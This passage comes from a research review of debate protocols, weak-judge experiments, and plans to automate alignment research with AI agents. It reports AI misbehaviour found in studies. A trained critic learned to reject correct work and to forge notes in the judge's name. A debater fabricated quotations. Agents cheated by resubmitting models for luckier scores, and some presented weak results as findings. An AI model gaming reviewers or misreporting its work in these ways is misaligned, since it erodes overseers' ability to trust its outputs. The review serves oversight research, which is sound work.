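DeepMind also used the same weights for Alice and Bob, and separate weights would have doubled the memory needed. The model that developers would deploy as Alice has therefore also been rewarded for fabricating quotations as Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the main reason to use debate is to stop such rewards for bad behaviour from turning into a general tendency to behave badly. Kenton and colleagues compared Alice's late solutions with the baseline's and didn't see the same hacking, but they didn't test how the model behaves outside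 mathematics.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the researchers plan to begin debate training before a model has any inclination to do this.

### How capable the judge must be

Researchers can measure whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts before any training begins. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, pairing stronger debaters with weaker judges. The critic could agree or disagree with a solution, and the consultant used for comparison defended a solution it had written itself, so neither had to argue for an answer it judged wrong.

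In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems, bringing the number of comparisons to eight. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
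| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

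Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only when the judge's ability is above a threshold that depends on the task. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic claims. The weakest judges either summarised the critic's argument without checking it or made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they checked.

The case for debate looks weaker in the last column of the table. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight comparisons, but it clearly beat a judge that read only the solution in just four. On mathematics, a consultant's extra speeches made every judge less accurate, often by persuading it to accept wrong solutions, so comparing debate with consultancy there overstates how much debate helps. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

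Even judges that gained from debate tended to follow the critic. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Following the critic is acceptable if the critic is free to agree that the work is correct. But if training rewards the critic for attacking everything, a judge that follows it will reject correct work, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the July run.

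A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the experiment tested a grader with extra help rather than debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial and said they planned to train models in both versions. The threshold is compatible with DeepMind's finding that a weakened judge gains from an extra round, because DeepMind's judge was a fairly capable model with its reasoning switched off, which may differ from a model that can't do the arithmetic.

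### Imitating training by sampling

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied optimisation without changing any model's weights. It used best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger N imitates longer training. For each problem, the group collected 50 solutions from a model, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, so it could increase the optimisation pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

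On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline. On logic puzzles, selection raised accuracy even without a critic. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles. On formal proofs, the critic helped but the rebuttal lowered accuracy. On all three kinds of problem, selecting the best critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary prompted critic.

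This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which critics that weren't trained alongside Alice did no better than no critic. One explanation is that best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model already produces, whereas training can gradually build up behaviour that was almost absent at first. A fixed critic may cope only with best-of-N. Arcadia also noted that its method handles each problem separately, so it can't reveal tricks that work on every problem, such as Alice impersonating the judge. Arcadia's confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic.

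The best-of-N proxy can also be expensive. Arcadia put the cost of a full set of samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about $500 per problem. At that price, its 28 problems would cost about $14,000, compared with roughly $250 for the MATS team's run on a small open model. But outsiders can apply best-of-N to leading models whose weights they can't train.

### Learning the prover-estimator equilibrium

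Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debate is the most direct test of whether models can learn the behaviour that is optimal according to a debate theorem. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, as the prover and another as the estimator, using questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge and labelled the subclaims as true or false.

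They updated the estimator on every iteration to match its probabilities to those labels, and the prover on every fifth iteration, as the theory recommends. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy moved around 60% without a clear trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

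Guan and Hou's results don't establish their claim that the failure is structural, with the theory's incentives giving gradual weight updates nothing they can follow. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations and barely changed from the original model, so it had hardly begun to respond to the incentives. The estimator couldn't learn even the simpler task of matching labels, which suggests that the models were too weak to play the game at all. The AI labels were also noisy. Guan and Hou listed small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they had no arguments with planted flaws to test obfuscation.

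The run is still evidence against assuming that a proven equilibrium is easy to reach. The theorem assumes a prover that can split a claim sensibly and an estimator that can judge the parts, and training produced neither. Guan and Hou proposed first getting reliable labels and coherent subclaims, then training the estimator alone, and testing hidden flaws only after both models learn steadily.

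## Which kind of evidence found problems early and cheaply

Guan and Hou published their test of prover-estimator debate about a year after the protocol appeared. *AI safety via debate* came out in May 2018, but eight years passed before anyone published a training run in which a critic learned to win by condemning correct work. The table compares these two cases with fourteen others to test whether some kinds of evidence expose bad assumptions sooner or with fewer resources.

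Lead times are approximate where a source gives only a year. Researchers recorded the resources they used in different units, and for most work done on paper the only record is the number of authors.

| Evidence, finder and date | Proposal | Assumption that failed | Lead time | Recorded cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: Ought, 2018 | Amplification, 2018 | A tree of subquestions stays small enough to finish | Under 1 year | About 100 participant-hours | Switch to judging answers |
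| People: Ought, October 2019 | Amplification, 2018 | People can find good ways to split a question | About 1 year | Over 60 people, 150 hours a week | Simpler written arguments |
| People: Ought, January 2020 | Amplification, 2018 | A flaw shows inside one piece of an argument | 1 to 2 years | 2,722 judgements | End of the experiments |
| People: Barnes and colleagues, late 2019 | Debate, May 2018 | A debater can pin an opponent to the flaw | About 1½ years | Four main researchers and contractors, six months | Repair by new rules |
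| People: Barnes and Christiano, December 2020 | Debate, May 2018 | An honest debater can find the flaw | 2 years 7 months | Two researchers, ten named helpers | Narrower claim |
| Counterexample: Christiano and colleagues, December 2021 | Nine strategies for eliciting latent knowledge, same report | Right answers to checkable questions carry over to the rest | None | Three authors; later $274,000 in prizes | Turn to explaining forecasts |
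| Counterexample: Christiano and colleagues, December 2021 | Amplification and debate, 2018 | With AI help, people can learn whatever a model learns | About 3 years | Same report | Search for other strategies |
| Counterexample: a forum commenter, undated | Prover-estimator debate, June 2025 | Both debaters have the same heuristics | Unknown | One comment | Irving stated the assumption |
| Proof: Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017 | Inverse reinforcement learning, in use by 2016 | Behaviour reveals what a person wants | 1 year or more | Two authors | Added assumptions |
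| Proof: Carey, 2017 | Off-switch game, 2016 | The machine's beliefs about its goal are correct | 10 months | One author | More conditions in later theorems |
| Proof and tests: Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 | Contrast-consistent search, 2022 | Consistency picks out truth | About 1 year | Tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters | Partial repairs |
| Proof: Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Debate, May 2018 | The honest debater can afford the work | About 5 years | Three authors | Repair by a new protocol |
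| Proof-checking: three researchers, by July 2026 | Prover-estimator debate, June 2025 | The first definition of stability supports the proof | About 1 year | Three researchers | Corrected proof |
| Training: Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Training on human approval, in use by 2018 | Approval tracks correctness | 6 years or more | 45 evaluators, 150 hours | Later tests of debate as a remedy |
| Training: Guan and Hou, 2026 | Prover-estimator debate, June 2025 | Training finds the behaviour in the theorem | About 1 year | Four days for the largest model | Unsettled |
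| Training: a run on competition mathematics, July 2026; Kenton and colleagues, August 2026 | Debate, May 2018 | A critic rewarded for winning does no harm | Over 8 years | About $250 for the July run | Word limits for critics |

### What the dates support

Counterexamples and proofs need only the text of a proposal, so someone could start looking for them the day it appears, but they didn't always come first. Ought's volunteers ran into oversized trees in the same year that Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification. The paper counterexample to the idea that people with AI help can learn whatever a model learns took three years, and the proof-based criticism of the honest debater's workload took five. The nine strategies have a lead time of zero partly because the same three people described and broke them.

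The claim that pen-and-paper work was cheapest holds up better, although it is based on counting authors. Most of these results took one to three people and no participants or large computers. ARC's prizes, which came to about $1,400 per proposal, paid for new strategies, and ARC supplied the counterexamples itself.

Training models has recently become cheap enough to compete with human experiments. At an assumed rate of $20 per participant-hour, one week of Ought's work in October 2019 would cost $3,000, enough for twelve runs like the one in July 2026. The comparison slightly favors training, since that run used a small open model and a single random seed.

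Training evidence on debate came years late, at first because the dialogue systems of 2018 were too weak to debate. A lack of models no longer explains the delay after about 2023, when Anthropic trained its first debaters. Arnesen and colleagues wrote a year later that earlier training hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. As Kenton and colleagues point out, both of those experiments assigned debaters their answers, and half the time the assigned answer was wrong. A debater that is assigned its answer can't learn to attack every solution it sees, so the experiments couldn't have revealed a critic that does. The last three years of the delay were therefore partly due to the choice of experiment. When prover-estimator debate appeared in 2025, models that could at least attempt it already existed, and the first training test came about a year later.

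### Why speed doesn't rank the methods

The kinds of evidence differed more consistently in which problems they exposed than in how quickly they exposed them. Proofs and counterexamples mostly concerned what a method can achieve at all, such as whether any amount of observed behaviour identifies a person's goals. The debate experiments with people showed what clever participants do when they want to win, which includes dodging questions and changing what a word means. Training runs showed what repeated reward strengthens, including the use of capital letters and notes forged in the judge's name. A proof about ideal debaters would not have predicted the forged notes, though a successful training run could not establish that a goal is reachable in every case. Ought's first result doesn't fit this pattern well, since it concerned the time it takes to split up work and nobody in those experiments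 was trying to cheat.

The methods also depended on one another. Barnes and colleagues connected the ambiguity in their physics debates to a known theoretical limit. Suppose a debate is about a long computation whose state takes more text to describe than the judge can read. A dishonest debater who claims a false result can describe the halfway state only vaguely. After two rounds, many exact states fit the debater's account of the first half and many fit the account of the second, but none fits both. The honest debater can't find out in a reasonable number of questions which half to attack.

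The fix also came from theory. Barnes told Filan (2021) that she had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but there were far too many to write down. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge, and this became cross-examination.

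### Finding a problem and convincing others

The lead time for obfuscated arguments depends on what counts as discovery:

- **May 2018:** The original debate paper asked whether a debater might slip in a flaw that its opponent fails to point out.
- **Late 2019:** Barnes and colleagues named arguments too "big" for either debater to understand as the next problem to work on.
- **December 2020:** Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for such arguments and examples from physics.
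- **April 2021:** Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't established the result in a way that other people should necessarily believe.
- **June 2025:** Irving wrote that the experiments since then had been too weak to detect the problem.

The lead time is zero using the first date and two years and seven months using the third. After seven years, there was still no robust experiment. Theory had found the problem first but gave outsiders little reason to act on it, and a reader who followed Barnes and Christiano's link to the earlier discussion reported that the document was private. Worked examples in ordinary language made the problem look like something a debater would actually do.

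Even then, there was little follow-up for some time. The team hoped that others would test its transcripts on outside experts, but Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021 and thought obfuscation needed a completely different approach.

A smaller warning from 2019, only a paragraph long, seems to have had less effect. Barnes and colleagues worried that whoever speaks first or last might gain an unfair advantage, and Evan Hubinger raised a related concern from competitive policy debating, where attack and defence are known to be unequal. The 2019 rules made both debaters argue and object simultaneously. In the run of July 2026, the critic had the last word and learned to save its denunciation for it. In DeepMind's experiment, too, the critic wrote after reading the solution, and Kenton and colleagues thought this gave it a clear advantage. The newer design had a practical reason.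 When the July team had two copies of a model propose rival solutions, the copies often produced essentially the same one and had little to argue about.

### Cases with no row

Every lead time here ends at publication, but researchers may know about a failure long before then. Anthropic noted in its 2023 update that it had written the core document several months earlier. Some failures may never be published, particularly at companies that have no obligation to report an abandoned method.

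The table also leaves out assumptions that survived a serious test, so its sixteen cases can't show how often a test by each method finds a fault. Untested assumptions are missing too, such as those behind cross-examination, which the experimenters could only approximate with people. Recursive reward modelling has no row either, but that isn't evidence that its assumptions hold.

Researchers chose their material to make failures visible. Barnes and colleagues looked for the easiest questions on which debate should have worked but didn't. This method is good for finding problems but poor for estimating how often they will arise. The number of rows also depends partly on how findings are grouped. Ought's three rows could count as a single finding about splitting questions, and the two rows from December 2021 come from one report.

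### Which method to fund next

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano wrote that the next question was probably better suited to theory or to experiments on models than to experiments with people. They were referring only to whether people could trust, without a debate, knowledge that a model picks up from patterns in data and can't defend step by step. Volunteers can't stand in for a model there, because the answer depends on how trained networks generalise.

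For research on debate, Barnes argued in 2025 for deep human experiments with a high standard of accuracy. She was "a bit less excited about pure theory work", but thought a mixture of theory and experiment could help. Irving also thought this high standard was what set the early experiments apart from later ones.

The 2019 team's procedure for such experiments was to run debates and see whether the honest debater won. If it won reliably, they planned to look harder for ways the rules could fail, using more debates, harder questions, outside attackers and a bounty. If it didn't, they reduced the failure to a clear example or a theoretical description, changed the rules and started again. A negative result could consist of just one question and one dishonest strategy that reliably wins.

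A positive result is weaker evidence, because stronger attackers might still win, but a fixed target avoids the risk of comparing against a flawed baseline. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on debate experiments, recalled a study in which stronger consultants made the judge less accurate. The AI judge in that study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so the baseline was too easy to exploit. Researchers later repeated the comparison with a judge trained to be better calibrated, and debate still did better.

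The UK's AI Security Institute has started instead from the finished argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out the case that a system trained by debate would be safe and takes its research agenda from the gaps. The case needs good human input, an answer to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees, meaning assurance that training tries out enough of what the model could do. It also needs training to continue after deployment, and it covers only settings where single mistakes aren't catastrophic. Writing such a document takes few resources and helps experimenters see which conditions to test, although it can't reveal a condition that its writers didn't think of. The institute planned to scale up research on debate greatly, and in 2025 it offered non-profits and academics grants of up to £200,000.

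Arcadia Alignment and Elasky and colleagues test protocols on existing models before any training. Arcadia argues that a good result from selecting among a model's outputs is necessary, but not sufficient, for training to work. If picking the sample the judge scores highest makes answers worse, training against the same judge probably will too. Arcadia gives two signs that its selection is strong enough to be informative. The proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points, and in some settings its accuracy fell as it won more often, as happens when a model learns to hack the judge during training.

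The word "necessary" is the weak point. Arcadia's null result on optimising the critic might persuade a funder that training one is a waste of money, but Kenton and colleagues concluded from their own runs that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. The main benefit they found was that accuracy stays near its peak as training continues, which a test done before training can't measure.

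Sampling is also cheap only in relative terms. Each of Arcadia's problems required about 52,500 calls to the debating model, and that number multiplies with every added round. To keep costs down, Arcadia switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning, and its critics often listed several false flaws before a real one, which made the judge less likely to accept the real one. Tests of long debates, where obfuscated arguments would appear, are therefore the most expensive to run with this method.

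Arcadia plans to compare its scores with full training runs, which would show how often the early test predicts the later result. The equivalent check for human experiments would be to train models to debate the 2019 physics questions, with enough room for long arguments, and see whether they discover the tricks that people used.

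## Assumptions in plans to automate alignment research

Experiments like these need skilled researchers, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore trying to have AI systems do some of the research.

OpenAI announced its first plan of this kind in July 2023 under the name "superalignment". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead a team that would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale it up with large amounts of computing power. They gave themselves four years. Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team but kept the aim. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had built a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some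 that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

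*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of plans to automate alignment research. Irving and Pfau, whose work on debate came up earlier, are coauthors. Agents of one generation work with people to study the next generation and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. Errors can add up over generations. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, ten in a row would have about a 40% chance of including at least one mistake.

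Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave out sabotage. They ask whether agents that aren't scheming could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong.

### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic has published the most detailed experiments. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, which means going along with a user's mistaken belief, with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a larger study of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, the system worked as follows:

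1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Other instances of Opus 4.8 checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use test data or copy a stronger model.
4. The code trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.
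5. The agents posted the score and code on a shared forum and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that training closed. A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If training closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A model that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

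For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and grades the responses.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as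 a direct comparison. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

In a smaller test, closer to what the plans require, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the audit score, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour the audit didn't cover.

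The version published as a paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title, and its abstract limits the claim to failures that researchers can already measure.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting unfamiliar inputs to models that work with tables. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, access to graphics processors and the web, and $3,000 in credit for calls to the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

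Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, and neither changed direction fundamentally after the first ten hours.

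Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software and found nearly all the same problems. The sample is still tiny. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

### Checking research and doing it

Delegating research saves effort only if checking it takes much less work than doing it. In Anthropic's August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in calls to the model, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960 and produced about 150 methods. If a researcher spent an hour checking each method, that would cost $22,500. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this expense by scoring the methods on benchmarks.

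Ought relied on the same idea when it switched to factored evaluation in 2019, but its trees of subquestions kept growing. Ought's judges had no clear rules to apply, and much of alignment research lacks them too. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because people's judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they run substitute tests and must judge how well the results apply to the real situation.

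Unlike Ought's judges, research reviewers can read the whole paper, rerun the code and take days over it, and they may not face an expert who is trying to fool them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the absence of such an expert may not help much, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A model can therefore become misleading even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The 2024 experiment in which trained models won approval for more of their wrong answers is a small example.

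Kirgis and colleagues found some contrary evidence. The agents could ask another AI system, which saw only the finished paper, to review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems that human experts did later. If AI systems judge research better than they produce it, developers could use their judgements as a training signal. However, the agents made poor use of the feedback, mostly adding caveats to the claims it criticised.

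However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything, as the critic in the July 2026 debate run learned to do, would have done just as well. The cheapest test is to give the same AI reviewers the two papers the human authors wrote. Two of the three outside reviewing tools were free, and a review from the third cost $60. If the AI reviewers rejected those papers as well, their verdicts on the agents' work would mean little. Kirgis and colleagues don't report making this comparison, and they say they can't establish how accurate the reviewers are.

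Accepting a good paper is still easier than finding a hidden mistake in one. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues proposed a harder test as future work, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI assistance to look for them.

### Sound pieces and an unsound whole

The August study also shows how separate checks can miss a pattern. Chen and colleagues tested each method separately and rejected any that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. With about 200 questions on a test, a method failed only if a score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten models' scores fell on IFEval, a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no effect on this ability, each score would be about equally likely to rise or fall, and all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times.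 Chen and colleagues report these drops themselves and explain that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

The agents' cheating worked in a similar way. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Each score is a valid measurement, but keeping only the highest is misleading. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

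Obfuscated arguments hide a false step, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem that could remain even if every step were right. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose also that the chance of scheming was 50% before the papers, and that each result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.002%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher. Checking each paper more carefully wouldn't reveal this higher risk unless someone questioned the theory itself.

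Obfuscated arguments were a problem in debate because the judge couldn't test the conclusion directly. Anthropic's researchers can test the finished model, as they did with Petri, whatever mistakes they or the agents made while developing it. This is the best reply to the worry that mistakes could hide among the pieces of the research. For the failures that Petri provokes, a flawed paper matters little if the model behaves well. But the audit only stands in for the situations people care about, so someone still has to judge how well its results predict the model's behavior in them.

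Another possible remedy is for an agent to select a few key papers for people to read, but people would then have to trust its selection. Safety engineers have also proposed drawing a network of which pieces of evidence depend on which. This helps with connections that someone has noticed.

Dividing work among agents may cause problems of its own. Anthropic researchers compared teams of AI agents with single agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned.

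Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of correlated events, which tend to happen together. The test would be easy to run, but they report no results. Suppose two neighbouring regions each have a 50% chance of drought next summer. A forecaster who treats them as unrelated would put the chance of drought in both at 25%, but the same weather affects both, so the right figure might be 40%. If agents get such combinations wrong when the outcomes are known, there is little reason to trust them to combine research results.

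### Five reviewers or one

If one AI reviewer misses a flaw 20% of the time, a developer can ask five and take a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses a flaw only about 6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority misses it 20% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. The middle row below shows an intermediate case, where one flaw in ten is invisible to every reviewer and the other misses are independent.

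| How the misses are related | One reviewer | Five reviewers | 25 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses shared by all | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| All misses shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle case, going from five reviewers to 25 gains almost nothing.

Stable arguments built by majority vote are also weak when the voters make the same mistakes. With AI reviewers, though, researchers can measure this overlap by giving several models the same questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

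In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much 130 language models agree, correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% instead, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, and a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The paper's own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident the models are.

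Goel and colleagues sorted models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

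*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. This tendency was stronger for more accurate models.

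Random choice isn't quite the right comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The models date from early 2025 or before, and neither study tested reviews of research, where the mistakes could be either more or less similar.

Using reviewers from different companies may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. In the larger set, having the same developer raised agreement by about seven points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about eight.

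Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 as the researcher, as the monitor that approved its code and as the final check for cheating. Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the Petri audits. Chen's team protected the results partly with measures that require no judgement, such as using the operating system to keep the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach. These measures work against leaks and copied data but can't detect a bad inference. Human reviewers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, so replacing a panel of AI systems with people wouldn't guarantee independence.

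One of the outside review tools used by Kirgis and colleagues recommended accepting early drafts that the others found weak. The agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Using several different reviewers helps only if the author can't choose which one to believe.

Researchers could test the assumption directly by giving several AI reviewers papers with known flaws and comparing how often the majority misses a flaw with the roughly 6% expected if their mistakes were independent. The test needs no model training and could use retracted papers or papers with planted errors. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues ran equivalent tests with multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes weren't independent.

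### From tasks with a score to tasks without one

Training works best where a computer can score the result, so developers hope that skill at scored tasks will carry over to research that nobody can score. One precedent is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Collin Burns and others, including Leike and Sutskever. They trained a small model on a task, had it label examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The larger model often outperformed its supervisor, and the researchers suggested that it already had the relevant knowledge and the labels only drew it out.

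Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Researchers usually report how much the method closes the gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels. Here it closed 3.3 of 7.1 points, or 46%. Goel and colleagues argue that the real ceiling is higher, at 89.2%, because the supervisor also knows things that the large model doesn't. Measured against that ceiling, the method closed 33% of the gap. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models made different mistakes, so this method, like panels of reviewers, could become less effective as models grow more similar.

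Early in 2026, Wen and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do this kind of training and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a response to the question of how to align models smarter than people. According to the blog summary *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days at a cost of $18,000, while two human experts recovered 23% in seven days.

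The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had the correct answers, and the agents could improve only because they saw the scores. People supervising a system that knows more than they do don't have the correct answers. Weak-to-strong training also uses labels for the same task that the model is later tested on, whereas an automated researcher would have to generalize from raising benchmark scores to quite different tasks, such as judging whether an experiment shows what its author claims. In theory, the baseline strategy in *Eliciting latent knowledge* fails at a similar step, when it has to generalize from questions people can check to questions they can't.

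Anthropic's August study and Kirgis and colleagues' main experiments both used Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's study, where the model had a score to raise, it beat the ideas of 28 researchers within hours. Kirgis and colleagues gave it no such score, and it wrote two papers that experts rejected. The studies also used different software and different standards, since the human ideas in Anthropic's study had only one try and the papers had to satisfy reviewers for a leading conference. Even so, the contrast is evidence against assuming that an agent's benchmark results predict how it will do on open questions.

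OpenAI's figures have a related gap. OpenAI reported that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, but it counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The excluded tasks probably include more of the open-ended ones.

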